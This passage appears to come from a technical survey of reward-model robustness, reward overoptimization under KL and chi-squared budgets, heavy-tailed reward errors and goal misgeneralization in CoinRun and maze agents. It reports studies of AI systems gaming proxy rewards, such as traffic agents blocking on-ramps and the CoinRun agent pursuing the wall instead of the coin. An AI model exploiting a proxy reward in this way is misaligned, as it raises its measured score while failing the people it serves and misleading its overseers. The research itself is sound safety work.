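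Plain weak-to-strong training of a Llama model on HelpSteer3 gave 75.74% accuracy on that dataset and 54.42% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. SEAM raised accuracy on the Anthropic data to 62.91% but lowered it on HelpSteer3 to 58.36%, well below the 74.03% of the small model that supplied the labels. ANCHOR scored 77.60% on HelpSteer3 and 61.15% on the Anthropic data, achieving most of SEAM's gain without losing accuracy on HelpSteer3.

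| Method and shifted test | Familiar data: standard → method | Shifted data: standard → method |
|---|---|---|
| Crome, altered wording | 74.6 → 74.0 | 60.0 → 72.7 |
| CausalRM, other mathematics sets | 67.9 → 70.1 | 83.0 → 85.6 |
| CausalRM, other dialogue sets | 70.6 → 72.3 | 59.7 → 62.3 |
| ReCouPLe (strict), swapped cube colours | 87.0 → 98.0 | 16.7 → 70.7 |
| TPO, combined shift | 86.9 → 87.0 | 82.6 → 85.3 |
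| WDPO, combined shift | 86.9 → 84.9 | 82.6 → 84.2 |
| SEAM, Anthropic helpfulness | 75.7 → 58.4 | 54.4 → 62.9 |
| ANCHOR, Anthropic helpfulness | 75.7 → 77.6 | 54.4 → 61.2 |

These results are consistent with the theory, which compares the best possible predictor of each kind. A standard reward model trained on limited data is not the best possible one, so extra structure can improve it on familiar data too. Several of the methods also use information that the standard model lacks. Crome adds a language model's judgements about quality, and ReCouPLe adds the reason behind each choice.

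In some tests, such as the false-clue experiment with CausalRM, resisting a shift lowers accuracy before the shift happens, but nobody measured the loss. If the researchers placed the phrase independently on each answer, it appeared only on the chosen answer in 64% of training pairs and only on the rejected one in 4%. A model that picked the answer with the phrase when only one had it, and guessed otherwise, would score 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.5, or 80%, on data with the same pattern. CausalRM scored 70.6% on test data where the phrase was useless. If CausalRM ignores the phrase completely, it would score about the same on data with the pattern, about nine points below the model that used the phrase. The researchers tested only after breaking the pattern, when ignoring the phrase could only help.

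A loss of accuracy on the training dataset doesn't guarantee a gain on other datasets, either. When Le and colleagues trained the same Llama model on UltraFeedback, SEAM lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback from 76.68% to 68.29% and on HelpSteer3 from 70.27% to 58.80%. Accuracy on the Anthropic data stayed about the same.

### Noise and real information

Whether a developer should want to drop a feature depends on how useful its information is. In many of these tests, the researchers made sure that the feature provided no useful information. A typo or paraphrase in reWordBench is not supposed to change the quality of an answer, and the colour of a cube has no bearing on its size. Yang and colleagues measured sensitivity to length on correct solutions to mathematics problems. CausalRM's average score hardly varied with length, while the other reward models tended to score longer solutions lower.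 Since every solution in that test was correct, length could not help to predict correctness. Removing such features loses almost no useful information, and the experiments support doing it.

Other features carry real information about the people who supplied the preferences. HelpSteer3's raters have their own standards, and a model that learns those standards predicts the raters' preferences better, even if the standards don't transfer to Anthropic's raters. A company whose users resemble the HelpSteer3 raters would lose accuracy by adopting SEAM.

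ReCouPLe shows a milder version of the same problem. On one training task from a set where each preference had several causes, a standard model scored 89.3%, while the strict and looser versions of ReCouPLe scored 84.3% and 82.3%. On a new task, the standard model scored 54.7% and the two versions scored 66.3% and 62.7%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the strict version may penalize legitimate differences outside the stated reason.

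Length is harder to classify because a longer answer may be padded or more complete. In existing datasets, raters tend to prefer the longer answer for helpfulness and the shorter one for harmlessness, so a developer who drops length loses a weak clue in both cases. None of these experiments separates padding from completeness. Wang and colleagues came closest when they penalized length in a reward model for general instructions. The resulting policies did better against a reference model than policies trained with a standard reward model and a simple length penalty. Reward models with a stronger invariance penalty also ranked shorter answers higher, but the experiment doesn't establish whether those answers were as complete as the longer ones.

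If raters value completeness and complete answers take more words, the longer of the chosen answers will tend to deserve higher scores. Both versions of the invariance penalty would then penalize a reward model for scoring completeness accurately. Crome is more likely to preserve the distinction between completeness and length. When an edit adds a missing step, Crome would label the longer, better answer as preferred, provided completeness is one of the five qualities its language model lists. A direct test would compare two edits of the same answer, one that adds a missing step and one that adds the same number of words of filler. A good reward model should raise its score only for the first.

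### Attributes nobody has named or varied

Each of these methods depends on a person or model identifying or varying the right thing. This is clearest with the invariance penalty, which covers only the attribute the developer has put into bins. To reduce discrimination, Wang and colleagues listed many demographic terms and grouped them into 60 bins. A policy could still exploit any attribute missing from the list.

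Crome uses a language model to name the qualities to keep, and its ties cover whatever attributes happen to vary among the existing answers. With a weaker open model doing the naming, accuracy on reWordBench fell from 72.71% to 67.90%, still above the standard reward model's 59.97%. Srivastava and colleagues say that whether the method can handle entirely new kinds of misleading attribute is an open question. ReCouPLe relies on the rater's reasons instead, so an attribute is not protected if nobody thought to give the relevant reason.

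CausalRM and ANCHOR don't require anyone to name the spurious features in advance, but they can draw only on their training data and the original language model's features. So if length and correctness always coincide in training, neither method can separate them better than an ordinary reward model can.

ANCHOR can also do worse than the small model that teaches it. When Le and colleagues used it to train a Qwen model on HelpSteer3, the model scored 56.82% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, compared with 59.43% for its teacher, and other settings of the method didn't fix this. Across all their shifted tests, ANCHOR scored an average of 5.45 points below a model trained on the target dataset's own labels, while plain weak-to-strong training scored 6.37 points below. A large model trained on the source dataset's original labels still fell short by 5.22 points. Most of the gap therefore came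 from differences between the datasets, and better use of the source data did little to close it.

TPO specifies kinds of shift instead of attributes, but it leaves out an important kind, a shift in the candidate answers. Jian and Yang allow the groups, the prompts and the preferences to vary, but they hold the distribution of candidate answers fixed because the answers in a recorded dataset don't change. In the invented example, the new writers' padding changed the answers, and training a policy against a reward model changes them too.

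## Optimization against a reward model as a source of shift

Training a policy against a reward model shifts the policy's answers towards whatever scores highly. Training the reward model to ignore length would discourage padding, but the policy could still exploit anything else that the reward model overrates. Unlike with a change of season or hospital, the developer partly controls the size of this shift by choosing how hard to optimize and how heavily to penalize departures from the reference policy.

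Best-of-*n* sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a reward model, and it requires no policy training. The reference policy generates *n* answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the reference policy pads 10% of its answers, and the reward model scores every padded answer above every unpadded one. The system then returns a padded answer 34% of the time with *n* = 4 and 81% of the time with *n* = 16. The developer sets the size of this shift toward padded answers by choosing *n*, without changing either model.

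### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Two measures of the distance between a policy π and its reference policy matter here. For a given prompt, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

and the chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)$$

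KL divergence and chi-squared divergence are both zero when the two policies are identical. Both depend on how many times more likely each answer has become, but KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. Chi-squared therefore rises much faster when a policy starts giving answers that used to be very rare.

For example, suppose a trained policy uses a trick in half of its answers. If the reference policy used the trick 1% of the time, the KL divergence is about 1.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the chi-squared divergence is about 24. If the reference policy used it only once in 10,000 answers, KL rises to 3.9 nats and chi-squared to about 2,500.

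A divergence budget, *K*, is a limit on how far the policy may move by one of these measures, usually KL. In best-of-*n* sampling the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 1.8 nats for 16 answers and 5.9 nats for 1,000.

### How true reward rises and then falls

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Measuring it takes many judgements of the true reward, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they called the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the larger model, then optimized against the proxies using best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning.

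As optimization continued, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward gained:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and falls to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*. Since *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a policy with four times the optimal KL divergence has no gain over the reference policy.

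The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, before they ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and it predicted the new results well. Larger proxies and more training data both helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

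Random noise in the proxy's scores can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the noise is Gaussian and independent of a Gaussian gold reward, the expected gold reward still rises with the proxy score, though by a smaller amount. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to reward-model failures outside the training distribution, such as continuing to reward length among answers much longer than those in the training data.

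*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning acted like early stopping. The policy ended closer to the reference, but its gold reward at any given KL divergence was no higher than without the penalty. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for the same improvement, so a KL budget that suits one method may not suit the other.

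Methods that skip the reward model, such as DPO, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates of DPO and similar methods, with a GPT-4 judge in place of the gold reward, and it fit well. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not stop the overoptimization.

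### A guarantee from correlation

These curves describe what happened in particular experiments, but a developer would rather know in advance how far it is safe to go. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee that requires one fact about the proxy, its correlation *r* with the true reward across the states and actions that a base policy visits. The base policy plays the same part as the reference policy, and reward hacking, in their definition, means ending up with less true reward than the base policy earns. If both rewards are in standard deviations under the base policy, then for any new policy

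$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The bound follows from writing the standardized proxy as *r* times the true reward plus √(1 − *r*²) times an error. Under the base policy, this error has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy at divergence χ² can raise the average error by at most √χ². The bound assumes this worst case, in which √(1 − *r*²)√χ² of the proxy gain comes from the error and the rest comes from the true reward.

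Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, so that √(1 − *r*²) is 0.6, and a policy has gained 1.5 standard deviations of proxy reward. If chi-squared is 4, the error can account for at most 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 of the gain. Dividing the remaining 0.3 by 0.8 gives a guaranteed true gain of at least 0.375 standard deviations. If chi-squared is 9, the error can account for 1.8, which is more than the whole gain, so the true reward might have risen or fallen by up to 0.375. The theorem guarantees a true gain only when chi-squared is below 6.25.

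The guaranteed true gain therefore depends on how large a chi-squared the policy needed to reach its proxy score. The same limit of √χ² applies to the proxy, so a proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations requires a chi-squared of at least 2.25. At exactly 2.25, the guaranteed true gain would be 0.75, twice the figure at 4.

The theorem suggests subtracting a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward during training, with a coefficient of √(1 − *r*²) times the proxy's standard deviation. A developer can only estimate *r* from trustworthy judgements of the base policy's own behaviour, not from the reward model's accuracy on another model's answers. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that there is no general assurance that a policy with a positive guarantee exists, so the developer has to train a policy and calculate its bound.

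### Limiting actions and limiting outcomes

The chi-squared divergence in the theorem compares the policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there, usually with less weight on later steps. The standard RLHF penalty compares only the policies' action probabilities in the states the new policy reaches. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, but they can differ greatly for an agent that acts many times in a row.

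Suppose an agent takes 500 steps, and making a certain mistake at any step ruins the run. The base policy makes the mistake with probability 0.0001 per step, which ruins about 5% of its runs. A new policy makes it with probability 0.01, which ruins 99% of its runs, yet its action probabilities differ from the base policy's by only 0.036 nats on an average step. A penalty on this average difference would be small, even though the occupancy measure changes a lot because the new policy spends much more time in ruined states. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a gain in true reward.

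They tested both kinds of penalty in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the true reward was shorter total commuting time and the proxy was average speed. A policy trained on the proxy alone made its autonomous cars block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway stayed fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the true reward measured health, while the proxy gave weight to reducing the cost of insulin. In the chatbot experiment, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy.

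| Median true reward over five runs | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.4 | −599.0 | 9.2 |
| Base policy | −2.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.8 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.9 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | – |
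| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | – |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the glucose task, penalties on actions failed to improve on the base policy, because giving slightly less insulin at each step left patients far outside the healthy range. Both occupancy penalties performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. Most of that improvement came from penalizing occupancy rather than from the choice between KL and chi-squared. In the chatbot experiment, results for the two penalties differed by 0.13, well within the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

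The comparison makes all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because each figure comes from the coefficient that gave the highest true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward well enough to choose that coefficient might not need the proxy. The researchers also report results across a range of coefficients. The occupancy and chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range, which matters more to a developer who has to guess the coefficient. But nobody can calculate an occupancy divergence exactly in a large environment, so the researchers trained a second network to tell the two policies' states apart and estimated the divergence from its output. Any error in that network weakens the control.

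### How much optimization the data can support

The correlation theorem takes the proxy as given. A developer who can still collect more comparisons would like to know how much further each extra batch allows the policy to move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer from a simplified model. Each possible answer has an independent Gaussian true reward with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes a fraction *p* of the answers relevant. If a developer has *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K* nats, the true gain over the reference policy is at most

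$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The minimum combines two limits on the gain. When rewards are Gaussian, moving *K* nats from a policy that ignores them can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2*K*). And *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt. Always picking the best of those would gain only about σ√(2 log(2*pM*)), because the expected maximum of a Gaussian sample grows that slowly with its size. Explicit constructions of datasets and proxies achieve gains of the same order. The comparisons can therefore support a budget of roughly log(*pM*) nats. A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one adds optimization that the data can't guide.

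Suppose every answer is relevant to every prompt, so *p* = 1, and a developer goes from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000. The supportable budget rises from log 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats to log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats. The gain grows with the square root of the budget, so a hundred times as much data multiplies it by √(13.8/9.2) ≈ 1.22, an increase of about 22%. If only 1% of answers are relevant, the budgets fall to 4.6 and 9.2 nats, and the same increase in data raises the gain by about 41%, from a lower starting point.

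Those budgets are rough even within the model. The constructed dataset compares every pair among √(2*M*) answers, so its information runs out at log √(2*M*), which is 5.0 nats for 10,000 comparisons and 7.3 for 1,000,000. The proportional gain barely changes, at 21%. But a developer with 1,000,000 comparisons who took 13.8 nats as a safe limit could exceed the 7.3-nat limit by a factor of nearly two.

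Aouad and colleagues tested the growth with *M* in a larger version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and grouped each prompt's answers into 300 pairs. They then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts to increase the number. For each proxy, they ran best-of-*n* sampling on 128 new prompts with *n* up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward at any *n*.

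For the smallest proxy, a constant plus a multiple of √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. Growth clearly depended on log *M*, but a statistical test could not distinguish √(log *M*) from plain log *M*, which explained 99.0%. With noise that flipped about a third of the labels, log *M* fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. With clean labels, the tests favoured √(log *M*) for the two larger proxies. The distinction affects planning, since a gain proportional to log *M* would rise by 50% between 10,000 and 1,000,000 comparisons.

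As in the occupancy experiments, the researchers used the gold reward to decide where to stop. The fits therefore show what a developer could gain with the right budget, but not how to find that budget. The largest *n* also corresponds to only 8 nats. The researchers leave tests with human preferences and real policy training to future work.

The theory explains why the gain in true reward has a ceiling, but not why true reward falls with further optimization. The researchers' ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so optimizing further against it never lowers the expected true reward. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must come from proxies that are overconfident about answers unlike their training data.

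A developer can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model, and continue optimizing. The law for *M* comparisons doesn't cover this, because it assumes the developer chooses the pairs without knowing the rewards. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that splitting a total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds would add *b* · *d* · log *k* to the final gold reward, if the constants stayed the same in every round. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies a related plan, in which the developer uses a fixed budget of trustworthy labels to repair the proxy before optimizing. The resulting loss depends on which answers the developer chooses to label.

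### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The limit of σ√(2*K*) on the gain from *K* nats depends on the Gaussian assumption. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL budget can fail completely without it. In the paper, the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target proxy reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. If the error causes the heavy tail, such a policy can have almost the same true reward as the reference policy.

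For example, suppose the error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³ for every *t* above 1. A policy could behave like the reference policy except that, in a fraction 2/*t* of cases, it gives answers with errors above *t*. Those answers have an average error of 1.5*t*, so the proxy reward rises by about 3 whatever *t* is.

| Error threshold *t* | Share of such answers before | Share after | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
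|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 2% | 0.18 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.2% | 0.027 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.02% | 0.004 | 40,000 |

The policy can get the same false reward with less and less KL divergence by choosing rarer and more extreme answers. Chi-squared divergence rises at the same time, so a limit on it would rule these policies out. This is why the correlation theorem needs no assumption about tails. It relies only on the error's variance, which is finite in this example. It would give no guarantee if the variance were infinite.

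Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove a similar result for Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed Rényi budget limits how much proxy reward a policy can gain. They also trained small language models on a proxy reward made heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. The models' score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. The powers preserved the proxy's ranking of the answers and changed only the size of the extreme scores.

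The policies in Kwa and colleagues' theorem exist, but training won't necessarily produce them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to raise the divergence and the reward together. A developer can also remove the heavy tail by capping the reward, but this would create a new error if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. For instance, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

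### Are the tails heavy in practice?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly Gaussian. On random strings of tokens, the smaller one's scores also looked Gaussian, but the larger one's were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best they found scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model would almost never have written it. A policy that used it in 1% of answers would gain about 0.02 points on average, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model. They conclude that the reward models appear light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that their errors are light-tailed too.

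*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found similar results with a newer reward model, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series that scored attempts at competition mathematics problems. In nine further cases chosen to check two earlier ones, the top fifth of the scores closely followed a Gaussian curve, although the rest of the distribution was lopsided and had several peaks. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they found heavier tails when a policy was exploiting a reward model's weaknesses.

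*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated reward tails for 500 prompts and found that they ranged from light to heavy. This is compatible with Kwa and colleagues' finding, because *Best-of-Tails* calls a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum, and a score with a maximum can't produce the unlimited false reward in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. In the paper's theory, selection based on KL suits light-tailed prompts, while more cautious selection based on chi-squared suits heavy-tailed ones. A method that chose between the two for each prompt generally reached a higher true reward than the cautious rule, without the late decline of best-of-*n* sampling.

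Estimates of tail heaviness deserve some caution. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) estimated how heavy the tails of toxicity scores were. Adding noise to a language model's inputs appeared to change the tail index, a standard measure of heaviness, by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts per condition, but by only 0.009 with 30,000. Scores bounded between 0 and 1 also appeared to have very heavy tails, but not when Zhou put the same scores on an unbounded scale. The scores did not come from reward models, but Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues didn't check whether their estimates were stable under small changes in the definition of the tail.

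Sampling 16,000 texts also gives little information about answers rarer than one in 16,000, and the false rewards in the table above that are easiest to obtain come from answers that the reference policy gives once in a billion or a trillion times. An adversarial search can find rarer answers than sampling can, but failing to find any with false rewards doesn't prove that none exist.

Even light-tailed errors don't guarantee that stronger optimization raises the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors, weakening the KL penalty lets the true reward grow without limit, but their proof assumes that the error is independent of the true reward. They think Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall because that assumption failed. In one of their examples, the true reward is Gaussian, answers of ordinary quality get noisy scores, and very good and very bad answers get scores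 equal to their true reward. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but an extremely high score is much more likely to come from an ordinary answer with a lucky error than from an excellent one. Selecting hard enough on the score therefore brings the average quality back to its level before selection.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, find the same effect in problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of correct answers are Gaussian with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, best-of-*n* sampling improves accuracy at first and then reduces it. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one after roughly *n*\* samples, where

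$$\log n^{*} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}$$

With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, that happens at about 260 samples. As *n* grows further, accuracy falls towards zero, even though neither distribution has a heavy tail. The researchers' experiments with real reward-model scores are consistent with this account. So a developer who has confirmed that a reward model's scores are light-tailed still needs to compare the spread of scores for good and bad answers.

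### Divergence budgets and shift bounds

A divergence budget *K* and the shift bound γ in anchor regression both let a developer keep a flawed proxy as long as the system stays in a region where the proxy's errors are tolerable. The developer can enforce *K* by estimating the KL divergence from the two policies' output probabilities during training and stopping when it reaches the limit, but can only assume that the world will stay within the region set by γ.

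The bound γ covers only directions that varied in training, whereas a divergence budget covers every direction in which the policy might move, because making any answer more likely adds to the divergence. If the reference policy assigns an answer zero probability, both divergences become infinite once the new policy assigns it any, so a finite budget rules that answer out.

The budget, though, limits harmful and harmless movement alike. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can use up KL on changes that affect neither reward, while a small, well-aimed change can substantially alter its behaviour within a small budget. They also thought their scaling laws might break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward.

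The developer can enforce the budget only on the policy, so it doesn't limit other deployment shifts. Suppose a company trains a chatbot for specialists with the earlier proxy, whose correlation was 0.8, and stops at a chi-squared of 4 and a proxy gain of 1.5. The guaranteed true gain is 0.375 standard deviations. The company then opens the chatbot to the general public, whose judgements of the base policy's answers have a correlation of only 0.6 with the proxy. Even if the policy, its chi-squared and its proxy gain stay the same, the error can now account for 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations of proxy reward. This is more than the whole proxy gain, so a true gain is no longer guaranteed. The company's training logs would look the same, and it would need judgements from the new users to detect the problem.

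## Learned goals that match the intended goal only in training

Most of the failures described so far came from the reward model, which relied on signals that stop working or overrated answers that a policy then learned to produce. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as happened with the agent that followed the red expert from sphere to sphere.

Invariance reduces performance less for goals than for predictions. The invented reward model lost 12 points of accuracy by ignoring length, because length carried useful information. But if two goals call for the same behaviour in every training situation, an agent with the wrong goal earns as much reward in training as an agent with the right one. The developer would therefore lose no training reward by insisting on the right goal, but it is difficult to tell which goal the agent has learned.

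*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) illustrates this with an assistant that learns from a customer's past choices which flights to book. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and searches for weights that predict her choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, especially stops. In both training examples, she chose the only non-stop flight. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 predict those choices equally well, although they describe someone who likes expensive night flights.

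Now suppose the assistant must choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 9. Under the customer's own weights, the flights score −4 and −12, so she would fly by day. Under the learned weights, they score 4 and 11, so the assistant books the night flight. More training examples like the first two would not have prevented this error, but one choice between two non-stop flights could have.

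*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Behaviour in training can't show which of the two goals was learned, just as training data can't determine the coefficient for an unseen direction.

### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to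 the end of the level. It could still get past the obstacles, so it had kept its skills, but it behaved as if its goal were to move right.

An average score can hide this failure, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The trained agent's small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, with the coin visible behind it, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

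Moving the coin in a few training levels largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in a different share of the levels each time. Doing this in just 2% of the levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the range of positions instead. When they trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, it learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

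The same remedy worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and enlarged the region in each experiment. The mouse kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

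In another maze, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then gave the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Training would have been identical whether the intended goal was lines or yellow objects, so the reward could not determine which goal the agent learned. That depended on the algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback.

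The CoinRun agent's actor, which chose its moves, and its critic, which estimated how much reward would follow, learned different proxies. Even close inspection of the agent's internals might therefore have misled its developers. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was present, which suggests a goal of reaching the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it and continued right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall.

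The information missing from training can be very small. Armstrong and colleagues' method, ACE, compared training images with unlabelled images from 50 of the new levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at one example of each, and that choice supplies a single bit. After further training in the new levels on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how an agent trained on the true reward scores in such levels, so the failures in the other 28% could be due to the game's difficulty as much as to any fault in the goal.

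### When the right goal costs reward

Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with little experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy for it. In one of their own tasks, an agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, but earns reward only for opening chests. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to collect every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Collecting keys may be an easier goal to learn because keys are a more frequent signal of progress than chests.

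An agent with incomplete information can also do worse in training if it ignores a proxy. In a hypothetical variant of CoinRun, the agent starts in the middle of the level and the coin is at one end, which is the right-hand end in 80% of training levels. The agent can see the coin in 60% of levels, whichever end it is at. If the agent goes to the coin when it can see it and otherwise picks an end at random, it gets 80% of the coins. If it goes right whenever it can't see the coin, it gets 92%. Position is a shift-sensitive proxy here, with the same gain and risk as length in the invented reward model.

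But both of those agents have the intended goal. An agent whose goal is to go right gets 80% of the coins in training, but only 20% if a shift puts 80% of them on the left. The developer loses 12 points by making the agent ignore position as evidence of the coin's location, but none by making it pursue the coin.

When a developer can't tell two goals apart, making an agent cautious may also reduce its performance. Armstrong and colleagues trained a "prudent" version of ACE without the human's one bit of information, having it pursue the average of its two candidate rewards. It got the coin in 65.42% of levels, about six percentage points less than the version given the right goal. Shah and colleagues suggest having an agent defer to people whenever the goals that fit its training favor different actions. They warn that the agent could be too conservative if it acted only when all those goals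 favored the same action.

### Misgeneralized goals beyond CoinRun

Shah and colleagues reserve the term goal misgeneralization for cases where the agent could do the intended task in the new setting with a little tuning, but competently does something else. When they turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a failure of capability. This did little harm, since doing nothing or moving at random usually earned a reward of 0 or 1. When the agent followed the expert that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept its skills but did far worse than a random policy.

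Several of their examples involve no outside change to the environment. In one, an agent earns reward for collecting apples and can pick up shields to protect itself from monsters that chase it. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which shields were useful because monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training contained the information needed to learn the intended goal, since apples earned reward and shields never did. But overvaluing shields reduced its reward so little over 25 steps that training didn't correct it. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem.

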